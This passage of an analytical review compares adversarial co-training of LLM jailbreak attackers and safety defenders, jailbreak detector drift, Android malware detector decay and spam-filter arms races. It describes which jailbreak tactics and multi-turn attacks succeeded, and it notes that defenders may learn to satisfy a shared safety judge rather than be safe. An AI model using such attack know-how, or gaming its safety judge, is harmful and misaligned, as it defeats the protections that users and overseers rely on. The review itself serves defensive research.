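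The second column is also evidence against an equilibrium, in which the attacker would have nothing to gain by switching to another strategy. An untrained model beat MAGIC's defender 10.5% of the time, nearly three times as often as the attacker trained against that defender, and DACE's attacker did even better.

DACE fails the same test. Its own attacker beat its defender 5.3% of the time, about half the untrained model's rate. Yu and colleagues take the low figures in the last column as evidence of a strong defence, and the attacker's success against outside models supports that reading. But the attacker hadn't found its best response to that defender. Perhaps the defender had learned to recognise elaborate rewriting, and plainer requests got past it more easily. The judges' scoring may also have differed, since GPT-4o scored this test and Qwen3Guard supplied the training rewards.

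### Attack collapse and forgetting

Yu and colleagues call MAGIC's problem attack collapse, meaning that the attacker concentrates on a few tactics that earn high rewards. To measure it, they sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, such as role play or technical language. If *p*<sub>b</sub> is the share of attacks in cell *b* of the grid, the attacker has collapsed when:

$$\frac{-\sum_b p_b\log p_b}{\log 120}<\tau$$

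The ratio is 1 when the attacks are spread evenly over all 120 cells and 0 when they all fall in one. The threshold *τ* is a matter of choice.

Attack collapse can cause a defender to forget. If the attacker stops using a tactic, the defender no longer trains against it, and later updates may erase what it learned. DACE has separate remedies for attack collapse and forgetting.

The first is a reward for diversity. The training program keeps an archive of successful attacks, sorted into cells, and calculates how much a new attack would even out the numbers in each cell. It divides the increase in evenness by the largest increase that any cell could provide, because a single attack barely changes a large archive and the undivided reward would shrink towards zero. An attack in the least-used cell earns the full reward, and one in an overused cell earns nothing. Failed attacks earn half as much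 as successful ones, which encourages the attacker to keep exploring.

The second remedy is to train the defender on old attacks. Each batch contains 64 new attacks and 32 from the archive. For each archived attack, the program counts *s* successes and *f* failures against recent defenders and estimates the chance that it still works as:

$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

The program favours attacks with a high estimate, but also retries some that have little evidence. After every round it reduces the counts by 10%, so that old results lose influence as the defender changes. It deletes an attack once the estimate falls below 0.45 and the attack has more than two results. An attack that worked once and then failed four times has an estimate of 2/7, so the program deletes it.

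Deleting defeated attacks saves space, but it carries the same risk as dropping the double guard in the two-tactic game. Once the defender reliably resists a tactic, examples of it disappear from the archive, and later training could undo the resistance. The defender could then not practise against the tactic again until the attacker rediscovered it. The diversity reward makes rediscovery more likely by encouraging the attacker to return to neglected cells.

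When Yu and colleagues removed the diversity reward, the attacks covered only 34.7% of the grid, although the defender still resisted old attacks almost as well as in the full system. When they removed the archive instead, the attacks covered 99.1% of the grid, but early attacks succeeded 3.4 times as often as they did against the full system's defender. A wide range of new attacks therefore didn't stop the defender from forgetting how to resist the old ones. But the experiment doesn't show a full cycle, in which the attacker returns to its early tactics and the defender relearns how to stop them.

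DACE's attacker may also be less varied than its coverage suggests. Over the last 15 training steps, its attacks reached 88% of the cells, compared with 46% for MAGIC's. But it used most of those cells rarely, and on the evenness ratio used to define collapse it scored 0.72, close to MAGIC's 0.71. The comparison is rough, because DACE's attacker labels its own attacks, while Yu and colleagues labelled MAGIC's afterwards.

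In DACE's cross-play matrix, both sides kept improving against fixed opponents, and no attacker succeeded against a later defender more than 1.88% of the time. Together with the attackers' rising success against outside models, this is the clearest sign of escalation in these experiments. The margins are tiny, though. If the matrix used the same 320 requests as MAGIC's, the matched success rates of 1.56% to 3.44% represent only 5 to 11 successful attacks.

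### Two and three rounds of full retraining

Other groups have retrained each side at length before turning to the other. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker began with tactics that GPT-4o had extracted from ten research papers on jailbreaks. It analysed its failed attempts, generated new tactics and then trained on whatever worked. The researchers gave it eight tries at each of 100 goals and counted a goal as a success if any try worked. They didn't report results for the pairings marked with a dash.

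| Attacker | Original defender | Defender after round 1 | Defender after round 2 | Outside model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | – | – | 39% |
| After round 1 | 73% | 4% | – | 57% |
| After round 2 | – | 9% | 7% | 60% |

The last column shows results on a well-defended model that neither side had trained against. Unlike MAGIC's attacker, this one didn't get worse there, so the low rates in the middle columns are due more to the defender than to a weaker attacker. The attacker's tactics also changed. Fictional scenarios and role play made up about a quarter of the successful attacks in the first round but less than 5% in the second, when neutral technical language and indirect questions largely replaced them.

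This pattern would fit a contest in which the success rate settles while tactics keep changing. But the experiment stopped after the defender's second retraining, before any attacker had trained against that version, so the 7% is the success rate of an attacker trained against an older defender. The fall from 9% to 7% is also a difference of only two goals out of 100.

To limit forgetting, Wang and colleagues restarted the defender from the original model in each round, rather than continuing from the latest version, and trained it on the successful attacks. This prevents one round's training from overwriting the previous round's, but it also makes the experiment unsuitable for testing whether ordinary successive updates would lead to a cycle.

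When they started with a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason, the attacker succeeded on 73% of goals after the first round. When they started with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, it succeeded on only 8%. If they had tried only the weaker model, they might have concluded that the original defender was already safe.

Markasserithodi and colleagues ran CHASE for three rounds. In each round, the attacker trained against the latest defender, and the defender then trained on the attacks that worked. The harm scores again run from 0 to 1.

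| Measure | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's harm score against five outside methods | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |
| Attacker's success rate | – | 51% | 62% | 76% |
| Attacker's harm score | – | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The defender improved by 0.207, 0.110 and 0.047, with each gain after the first about half the one before. Markasserithodi and colleagues interpret this as convergence. If the halving continued, the score would level off near 0.07, but three rounds are too few to establish a trend.

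The attacker's success rate rose in every round, but it counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success. The replies became less convincing and less specific, and so less useful to the attacker. A developer who looked only at the success rate would conclude that the attacker was winning.

Assuming the researchers scored each attacker against the defender it had trained against, the attacker's harm score fell only slightly, from 0.24 against the first retrained defender to 0.22 against the second. The score for outside methods fell from 0.272 to 0.162 against the same two defenders. Retraining the attacker therefore made up for most of the defender's improvement. The over-refusal figures come from the first round, so later defenders may also have refused more harmless requests.

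### A success rate that levels off

The experiment in *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing a stable success rate while tactics change. The defender is a filter that checks each action an AI agent proposes, such as a bank transfer. Most of the attacks are prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. Each side keeps a library of written advice, which a language model revises after studying successes and failures. Neither side changes its model's weights.

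The attacker and the filter took turns updating, four times each. The researchers then tested every attacker against every filter on the 65 training scenarios, allowing five tries per scenario. The attackers' average success rate was 51.0% against the original filter, 36.5% after one update and 32.7% after two. It stayed between 32.7% and 37.5% against the later filters, and the researchers chose the filter from the second update for their main tests.

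Each new attacker beat the current filter slightly more often than its predecessor had, by 1.6, 4.7 and 1.6 percentage points. The next filter reversed the first gain but not the second, as the third attacker's success rate rose from 35.9% against the then-current filter to 37.5% against the next one. The third attacker did best against the first three filters, the second attacker against the fourth, and the last attacker against the fifth. One would expect an older attacker to do best against a newer filter if the filter had lost some of its earlier resistance, as happens in a cycle. But one scenario changes a success rate by about 1.5 points, so these differences may be noise.

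To prevent a cycle, Man and colleagues treated saved versions of their models as the options in a zero-sum game, calculated the equilibrium mixture and drew training opponents mainly from it. The final filter let through 31.1% of attacks in a separate test, compared with 36.2% when they used only the latest opponent in training. This agrees with what game theory predicts about training on recent attacks alone, although each figure comes from a single training run.

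They also found that explaining refusals helps attackers. In the same test, an untrained filter let through 30.3% of attacks when it rejected actions with a fixed message and 39.3% when it explained its reasons, because the attacker could use the explanation to plan its next try. Training lowered the rate for a filter with explanations to 31.1%, and the agent completed more of its legitimate tasks than it did with the fixed-message filter.

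### Outside attackers and shared judges

A defender can resist the attacker it trained with but remain vulnerable to others. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after co-training. The first two columns use undisguised HarmBench requests. AutoDAN-Turbo is a program that collects and reuses tactics that work. In the multi-turn attack, another program plans a whole conversation and adapts it to the replies. The attack counts as successful on a goal if any of ten plans works.

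| Training | Plain requests, Qwen3Guard as judge | Plain requests, GPT-4o as judge | AutoDAN-Turbo | Multi-turn attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 25.6% | 75.0% | 94.9% |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% | 66.9% | 89.9% |
| MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% | 54.7% | 85.4% |
| DACE | 0.9% | 12.2% | 42.8% | 79.1% |

All three methods helped against every attack, so the defenders learned something general. But the multi-turn attack still succeeded on at least 79% of goals. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' own tests, its success rate fell from 88% to 80% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 76% to 66% for the larger one. In all three systems the attacker sends a single message during training, so the defender never trains against a harmful request spread over a conversation.

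AutoDAN-Turbo's 42.8% success rate against DACE is far above the 1.56% to 3.44% that DACE's own attackers achieved in matched tests. Some of that gap comes from AutoDAN-Turbo's repeated tries at each goal. Even so, much better attacks existed than the ones DACE's attackers were using, so their low success rate doesn't show that the contest had settled. The gap was even wider in the lifelong experiment. After the first round, the defender's own attacker succeeded on 4% of goals, while an outside method succeeded on 96%, as scored by a rule-based judge. After the second round, the outside method still succeeded on 38%.

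In the first two columns, the attack success rate on plain requests before training was almost the same whether Qwen3Guard or GPT-4o judged the replies. After DACE's training, it was 0.9% with Qwen3Guard as judge and 12.2% with GPT-4o. Qwen3Guard had supplied the rewards for both MAGIC and DACE, so these defenders may have learned to produce replies that it classifies as safe rather than replies that are safe. That can't be the whole explanation, because Self-RedTeam's defender shows a similar gap and Liu and colleagues normally trained it with WildGuard. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are both specialised safety classifiers and may make similar mistakes, or the Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o tests may have differed in other ways.

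Other checks suggest the improvements are real but smaller than the training judge's scores indicate. When Liu and colleagues trained with Qwen3Guard and kept WildGuard for scoring, most of their safety results improved further. Yu and colleagues rescored DACE and MAGIC with two other judges, and DACE kept its lead.

A shared judge can also let co-training settle while the defender still gives some harmful answers. If the judge labels a certain kind of harmful answer as safe, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender gets no penalty for giving it, so training doesn't push either model to change that behaviour.

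## Replays of dated spam, malware and jailbreaks against old and new detectors

Laboratory contests last a limited number of rounds, and researchers choose the attackers. Real attacks provide a longer record. With dated samples of spam, malware or jailbreaks, a researcher can train a detector on everything up to a given date, freeze it and test it on later samples. If its performance falls, the cause is drift, which is change over time in the attacks or ordinary inputs it receives. For a fuller test, the researcher can run old and new detectors on both old and new attacks.

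### Why the dates have to stay in order

Many published tests ignore dates. In cross-validation, a standard way to test a classifier, researchers shuffle the collection, divide it into (usually) ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat until every part has been tested on. A detector may then be tested on malware from 2014 after training on malware from 2016. This makes detection much easier, because malware comes in families of similar variants, and a shuffled training set is likely to include a member of each family. In real use, a detector also has to catch families that didn't exist when its training ended.

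In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested two published detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. Drebin uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid models how the functions in an app call one another. With shuffled dates, Drebin's F1 score was 0.91 and MaMaDroid's was 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers trained both on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores were 0.58 and 0.32.

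Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test. Every training sample must be older than every test sample. The harmless and malicious samples must come from the same period, because otherwise the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by spotting functions that Android added later. The test must also contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android.

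The third rule matters because F1 depends on how common malware is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it raises 80 correct alarms and 18 false ones, for an F1 of 0.81. If 900 are malicious, the same detector raises 720 correct alarms and 2 false ones, for an F1 of 0.89.

### How quickly frozen malware detectors decay

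Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested Drebin over a longer period in *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the same study. They trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it, unchanged, on each month's apps from 2015 to 2018.

| Year after training | F1 in each quarter | F1 for the year |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75, 0.74, 0.74, 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Second | 0.50, 0.53, 0.57, 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Third | 0.31, 0.33, 0.46, 0.44 | 0.39 |
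| Fourth | 0.40, 0.43, 0.55, 0.14 | 0.39 |

The score hardly moved for nine months and then fell by a third within half a year. A short replay can therefore miss most of the decay. It can also give a misleading comparison between detectors. Over two years, a neural network using Drebin's features seemed to age better than Drebin, but over four years their average scores were almost the same, at 0.49 and 0.50.

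Other kinds of malware changed more slowly. Kan and colleagues trained a detector for Windows programs on the first three months of 2017. Its score dropped in early 2018 and then levelled off, averaging 0.80 over 21 months. The drop is partly artificial, because the people who assembled the collection deliberately included more elusive malware for 2018. The score of a detector for malicious PDFs stayed stable and averaged 0.97, but that test lasted only ten weeks. Kan and colleagues suggest that Android malware changes faster because mobile technology does, while Windows has longer development cycles and the PDF format is stable.

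### What it costs to keep up

The obvious remedy is to retrain the detector every month, but someone has to label the new samples as harmless or malicious. Kan and colleagues compared several labelling budgets for Drebin. When they labelled only some of the apps, they chose the ones the detector was least sure about.

| Share of new apps labelled each month | Labels over four years | Average F1 |
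|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 |

Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, the 1% budget of about 42 apps a month takes half a day's work and achieves nearly half of the possible improvement. Labelling everything would take 52 days of work for each month of apps, and the score would still be below the 0.85 that Drebin got on this collection with shuffled dates.

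In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) looked for a better way to choose which apps to label. Their network represents each app as a point. Training pulls malware from the same family close together, keeps different malware families fairly near one another, and pushes harmless apps far from the malware. If a new app's neighbours have conflicting labels, the system sends the app to an analyst to label.

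The detectors were first trained on apps from 2012, then tested month by month up to 2018. A frozen detector's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months, and it missed 38% of malware on average over the whole period. With labels for 200 new apps a month, about 5% of the total, the best earlier method missed 14% of malware and the new one missed 9%. The new method also had a lower false positive rate, 0.48% compared with 0.86%. On a second collection of apps, from 2019 to 2021, it still missed 28% of malware with the same number of labels.

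A test that keeps the dates in order can still overstate how well a detector works. In *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024) repeated these experiments and found that many later apps had exactly the same features as an app in the training data (10–40% in the older collection and 10–30% in the newer one). When they removed these repeats from the test, the new method's miss rate rose from 10% to 14% on the older collection and from 29% to 43% on the newer one, again with 200 labels a month. Repeats also occur in real use, but a simple list of known malware could catch many of them, so the higher miss rates better show how the detector handles new malware.

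A detector can also leave unfamiliar samples unclassified. Transcendent, the successor to Transcend, does this by comparing each new app with known examples. If the detector calls an app harmless, Transcendent measures how unusual the app would be for a harmless one, then calculates what share of known harmless apps are even more unusual. If that share is small, the verdict isn't credible. Transcendent repeats the calculation for the opposite verdict, and if that looks credible too, confidence in the original verdict is low.

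When Kan and colleagues added Transcendent to the frozen Drebin, it set aside 29,391 apps over four years, about one in seven. Average F1 on the remaining apps rose only from 0.50 to 0.54. Checking every app it set aside by hand would take about 15 times as much work as the 1% labelling budget, for a smaller improvement.

Letting the detector label its own training data takes the least human work. An earlier Android system, DroidEvolver, did this, but Chen and colleagues note that later research found it quickly poisoned itself. Once a detector labels some malware as harmless, it trains on that mistake and becomes more likely to repeat it.

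### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues tried self-labelling on jailbreaks, with much better results. Their dated collection contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from 2023. Most of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. They recovered 76 templates from archived copies of the site. Each template has a gap for a harmful request. They then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. About half the time they favoured the most popular templates, to imitate novices, and the rest of the time they favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users.

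This produced 3,000 jailbreaks. The other 900 came from an existing collection, drawn from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, which the researchers filtered and relabelled largely by hand. They put a different harmful request into almost every jailbreak, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising requests. The harmless queries came from real chatbot conversations, from which they removed 54 hidden jailbreaks.

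The detector was a language model with 3 billion parameters that read only the user's prompt. Piet and colleagues trained it on the first month, with human labels, and then froze it. Its misses rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They also tested versions that they retrained every week on all the data so far. In one version, people labelled every new prompt. In the other, the previous week's detector did. The table shows the average share of jailbreaks that each version missed at two false positive rates:

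| Training | Missed at a 1% false positive rate | Missed at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weekly, with its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's jailbreaks were similar enough to earlier ones for the detector to label nearly all of them correctly, and training on them prepared it for the next small change.

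The self-labelling method needs enough human labels at the start and frequent retraining. When Piet and colleagues used human labels for only the first week, the detector could no longer reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining, 4.4% with monthly retraining and 4.5% with retraining every two months. A detector that was never retrained also missed 4.5%. Retraining on human labels kept the miss rate at 0.4% or less on all three schedules.

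They also tried to save computation by retraining the detector on only the half of the data it was least sure about. The retrained detector missed 2.2% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly more than the frozen detector missed. Choosing uncertain samples works for Android malware because an analyst supplies the correct labels. The jailbreak detector was trained on its own labels, which are most likely to be wrong for the samples it is least sure about.

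These results come from an easier contest than the one developers now face. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to get around it. They included only human-written, single-message jailbreaks that could carry any harmful request. The data also predate the learned attackers in the co-training experiments. Because 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, the detector would often have been tested on templates already in its training data. As with the Android apps, these repeats may hide some of the decay.

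In a small additional test, Piet and colleagues tried the continuously retrained detector on jailbreaks from two automated attack programs, GCG and AutoDAN, which were absent from the collection. Among the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, the detector caught 14% of GCG's and 10% of AutoDAN's, which suggests that its performance depends heavily on the type of attack.

Their second system, active monitoring, caught 79% and 51%. It starts from an exchange in which the model gave a harmful answer. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, and the system combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, it classifies the prompt as a jailbreak. Its performance didn't decline over the ten months because it tests what a prompt does rather than how it is worded. However, on the main collection it missed 4.1%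 of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, at a 1% false positive rate. Because it can't start until the model has given a harmful answer, it is also more useful for finding new attacks to train on than for blocking them.

### Comparing the speed of decay

The frozen Android detectors decayed much further than the jailbreak detector. Chen and colleagues' detector missed 38% of malware on average, while Piet and colleagues' missed 5.5% of jailbreaks at the end of its test. But the jailbreak test lasted only nine months, and Kan and colleagues' Android detector also looked stable for that long. It may also have helped that the jailbreak detector started from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text.

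*Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam* (Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda, 2018) trained a separate classifier on each year from 2000 to 2016 and tested it on the other years. The 2000 classifier's accuracy dropped sharply on spam from after 2001. The 2005, 2010 and 2015 classifiers remained accurate across the whole period, which suggests that spam changed less in later years.

The design probably exaggerates this stability. All the harmless mail came from the energy company Enron, mostly from around 2000 and 2001, which breaks Pendlebury and colleagues' second rule, so the later classifiers could do well by learning to recognise Enron's business mail. The classifier from 2000 also had much less spam to learn from. The replays therefore don't reliably rank the three fields, but they do show that Android detectors can become badly outdated within two years.

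### What old and new detectors add

A frozen detector gets worse over time whether the contest is cycling or escalating. If it learned to stop tactic A and attackers have moved to tactic B, it will miss B, whether B is a lasting improvement or the attackers will return to A next year. The detector can also get worse without any response from attackers, because harmless apps and queries change too.

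If attacks cycle, a frozen detector should recover when attackers return to old tactics. Drebin's score fits that pattern, rising from 0.31 to 0.55 before falling to 0.14. But the rise could also reflect which malware families were common in those months, and it doesn't show that newer detectors had lost the ability to stop them.

Running the newest detector on the oldest attacks directly tests for forgetting. If the detector misses attacks that an older version caught, attackers could benefit by going back to them. If it catches them all, a cycle that reuses the same attacks is impossible for now. This test is weaker than the laboratory cross-play tests because saved messages are fixed. A spammer from 2001 who could try new versions against a filter from 2009 might do much better than the saved spam does.

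Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, ran this comparison in 2010 with SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. Each of SpamAssassin's hundreds of rules adds points to a message that matches it, and the filter normally treats a message as spam once its total reaches 5. They tested six releases, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010, and used a clustering program to sort the messages into four groups by which releases caught them. The last row of the table combines the groups in proportion to their size.

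| Group of messages | Share of spam | 2002 release | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar throughout | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Caught from 2007 | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Caught from 2009 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Missed by the newest release | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| All spam | 100% | 30% | 39% | 35% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

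Later releases usually caught more of the whole collection, but they also missed some messages that earlier releases had caught. The 2003 release caught 20% of the third group, while the next three caught almost none of it. In the fourth group, the 2007 release caught a third of the messages and the 2009 release caught none.

Most messages in the fourth group date from before 2002. Guerra and colleagues think that an earlier release than those they tested had probably caught these messages, and that the rules against them disappeared as the messages became rare. Each new release dropped many old rules, and the 2009 release, for example, removed 253 of the 636 rules in the 2007 version. The rule writers seem to have focused on kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the total. The developer in the two-tactic game dropped the double guard for a similar reason.

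Spammers may have exploited the gaps, but the signs are faint. The fourth group grew slightly in the last years of the data. The 2007 release matched more rules than any other release on over 65% of spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of spam from 2007. By 2010 its share was rising again, and Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers may have gone back to a tactic that the 2009 release handled poorly. The increases were small, and the study has no direct evidence of why spammers changed their methods.

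The table also makes the differences look sharper than they were. The clustering program grouped messages by which releases caught them, so rates close to 0% and 100% are partly a result of the method. The researchers switched off every check except the rules about a message's content, so lists of known spam senders, for example, were not used. They tested no harmless mail, so a newer release might have caught more spam by being stricter.

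Detectors have also done better on attacks from before their training period than on later ones, which fits lasting improvement better than a pure cycle. If attackers merely alternated between two tactics, a detector trained on one would do badly on the other whichever came first, so older and newer attacks should be about equally hard to detect. When Pendlebury and colleagues tested malware detectors, Drebin scored 0.76 on malware from before its training period and 0.58 on later malware, while MaMaDroid scored 0.49 and 0.32. Similarly, Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda's later classifiers worked on early spam, while the earliest failed on later spam. These comparisons are rough because the detectors tested on older attacks were trained on different data from those tested on newer ones.

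Old attacks may be easier to stop because they never entirely disappear. In 2010, the newest SpamAssassin release was the best match for only about 60% of the spam, since many spammers were still using older methods. Ordinary retraining data therefore includes examples of old tactics, so a retrained filter is less likely to lose its ability to detect them. Guerra and colleagues suggest combining old and new filters to catch the spam that still uses older methods.

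Chen et al. and Piet et al. go further and keep adding new samples to the training data without discarding old ones. This becomes harder as the collection grows. An antivirus company can receive hundreds of thousands of new samples a day, so it eventually has to discard some old ones. Piet et al. expect a similar problem if their jailbreak detector runs for several years.

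## How spammers and filters adapted to each other in live systems

Replaying saved messages doesn't show how spammers react to each new filter. Researchers have studied these reactions by tracking how often spammers used particular tricks before and after filters detected them, and operators have described what happened when they blocked live attackers.

A history published by USENIX, a computing association, describes some of the early exchanges. Spammers used HTML, the formatting language of web pages, to hide telltale words from filters, and filter makers added programs that decoded it. Around the start of 2001, developers began reducing each message to a fuzzy checksum, a short code that barely changes when the message changes slightly, and comparing that code with a database of codes from known spam. Spammers then added unique gibberish to each copy. They also reported legitimate messages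 as spam to corrupt the database.

Spammers could also test their messages before sending them widely. Scientific American's *Spam* describes a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, whose operators tuned new campaigns by testing them on services such as Hotmail and Yahoo. Lowd and Meek's model assumes an attacker who can run such tests.

### Tricks that died out and tricks that survived

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), Pu and Webb applied SpamAssassin's rules to a large archive of dated spam to see how the use of each technique changed. According to Guerra and colleagues' summary, Pu and Webb found two main patterns, extinction, in which spammers eventually abandon a technique, and coexistence, in which they keep using it even though filters detect it.

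Pu and Webb attributed the extinction of spam techniques to successful filtering. Spammers' use of HTML to disguise words rose in 2003 and fell slowly from the end of that year, supposedly because filters had learned to detect it. Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin first included rules against these tricks in its 2004 release, which they count as support for this explanation. But the decline began before that release, so SpamAssassin can't have started it, although other filters may have.

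Pu and Webb suggested that coexistence may occur because some condition in the environment allows a spam technique to survive. One of their examples was putting illegal characters in the subject line. After SpamAssassin began to detect this technique in 2003, it became less common, then more common, and did not decline again until after 2008.

Guerra and colleagues extended the comparison to many more rules. Most techniques became less common once a release could detect them, but some spread. The table gives the share of spam that used each technique before and after SpamAssassin had a rule against it:

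| Technique | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message number | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Message in HTML only | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives a name typical of a home connection | 1% | 7% |
| Sending computer gives a name without a domain | 3% | 9% |

Guerra and colleagues list the first three techniques as extinct, though spammers were still using the third in almost a fifth of their messages. A technique can survive detection partly because a message that matches only one rule may score too low for SpamAssassin to block.

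How hard a technique is to change probably matters too. Of the ten surviving techniques that Guerra and colleagues list, five concern how the sending computer identifies itself, while all ten extinct ones concern the wording, format or labels of the message. A spammer can easily stop writing in capitals, but it is harder to make hijacked home computers look like a company's mail server.

Spammers also kept some easily changed habits for a long time. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) follows a public rule that matched a peculiar format in the line separating the parts of a message. In a collection that ran from January 2004 to May 2005, the rule matched 17% of spam and no legitimate mail. Spammers could have read the rule and changed the format, but many evidently didn't. SpamAssassin's developers had been debating whether to keep rules secret, and this one was evidence that a very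 successful rule could stay useful after publication.

### A replication with different proportions

In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman (2008) repeated the study on 169,274 spam messages from July 2003 to August 2007. About 60% came from a private mail server and the rest from a service with about 3,000 school users. They sorted SpamAssassin's rules into the two main patterns and a third, "complex", for techniques whose use fluctuated or combined different trends.

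| Pattern | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 48% | 51% |
| Coexistence | 13% | 31% |
| Complex | 39% | 18% |

In both studies, about half of the techniques died out, but coexistence made up a larger share in Irwin and Friedman's study than in Pu and Webb's earlier one. Most of Irwin and Friedman's coexisting techniques appeared in less than 10% of each month's spam, whereas Pu and Webb's were more common. Irwin and Friedman suggest that every technique eventually dies out and that some just take longer, but the larger share of coexisting techniques in their study doesn't support this idea.

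The disagreement may come from the definitions. Pu and Webb hadn't published their method of sorting techniques, so Irwin and Friedman invented one. They gave each month a score *b*, which was positive if the technique appeared at all and negative if it didn't, and added the scores with much more weight on recent months:

$$e(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{M}\frac{b(s,n)}{(M-n+1)^2}$$

Here *s* is the technique and *M* is the last month. Among techniques that didn't fluctuate much, those with a total above zero counted as coexisting and the rest as extinct. A rare technique that was absent for 48 months and first appeared in the last two would have a total of about 2.5, so it would count as coexisting. A technique missing from the last month counted as extinct, however common it had been before. Techniques that never appeared also counted as extinct, which inflates the number of extinctions.

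Irwin and Friedman acknowledge other differences that limit the comparison. They had about 3,400 messages a month, compared with Pu and Webb's 39,000, and used a later version of SpamAssassin that kept only 383 of the earlier version's 795 rules. The replication is therefore evidence that both patterns exist, but it doesn't support any particular ratio between them.

### The four-phase cycle at Facebook

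The archives don't show how quickly each side reacted. Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, describe the contest from inside a company whose system was then checking 25 billion user actions a day. They divide it into four phases:

1. In the attack phase, the attacker sends messages that the system hasn't yet recognised as an attack.
2. In the detect phase, the operator knows about the attack but is still preparing a response, for instance by training a new classifier.
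3. In the defence phase, the response is working and the attacker may not have noticed.
4. In the mutate phase, the attacker has noticed and is looking for a way round it.

The attacker controls the first two phases because little restricts it beyond its own resources and general sending limits. The defender controls the last two because the attack isn't working during them, and this includes the phase in which the attacker is changing its methods. Facebook therefore tried to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two.

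User reports and searches for unusual patterns shortened the attack phase. Tools that let engineers add new classifiers without restarting the system shortened the detect phase. Facebook lengthened the defence phase by hiding its responses. For example, messages from a suspected phishing account were still visible to the sender but not to the targets. Facebook lengthened the mutate phase by relying on features that were hard for attackers to change.

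An invented example shows how the lengths affect the attacker's profit. Suppose an attacker earns $100 an hour during the first two phases and nothing during the last two, and each new version of the attack costs $300 to prepare. If *T*₁ to *T*₄ are the lengths of the phases in hours, the profit per hour is:

$$\frac{100\,(T_1+T_2)-300}{T_1+T_2+T_3+T_4}$$

| Situation | First two phases | Last two phases | Profit per hour |
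|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 hours | 36 hours | $18.75 |
| Operator doubles the last two phases | 12 hours | 72 hours | $10.71 |
| Operator halves the first two phases | 6 hours | 36 hours | $7.14 |
| Operator cuts the first two phases to 3 hours | 3 hours | 36 hours | $0 |

In the last case, the attacker has no reason to continue. Stein and colleagues likewise say that an operator destroys an attack by making it unprofitable. As long as the attack remains profitable, the cycle can repeat indefinitely, but it does less damage per day if the attacker is in control for less of the time.

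Their main example is a phishing attack that began with deceptive messages from a small set of accounts. Some recipients followed a link and entered their passwords, and the attacker used their accounts to send more messages. Within a couple of hours, the number of messages was growing exponentially. Facebook detected the attack in the eighth hour and responded immediately, and the volume fell as owners got their accounts back. If the volume had been doubling every hour, detecting the attack an hour earlier would have roughly halved the number of messages sent before detection.

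This is why Facebook sometimes preferred a fast response to an accurate one. Stein and colleagues would rather accept a 2% false positive rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000.

They also describe several rounds of adaptation between Facebook and an earlier group of phishers, who sent messages with predictable subject lines. When Facebook filtered those, the phishers added punctuation, HTML tags and images. Facebook then used spam reports, signs of these disguises and the internet addresses the messages came from to catch them. The address checks forced the attackers to use botnets and networks of proxies, which are computers that relay traffic and hide its origin. Facebook stopped that attack, but similar ones kept coming. When its phishing classifiers later relied heavily on login location, attackers used proxies and botnets to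 evade those too.

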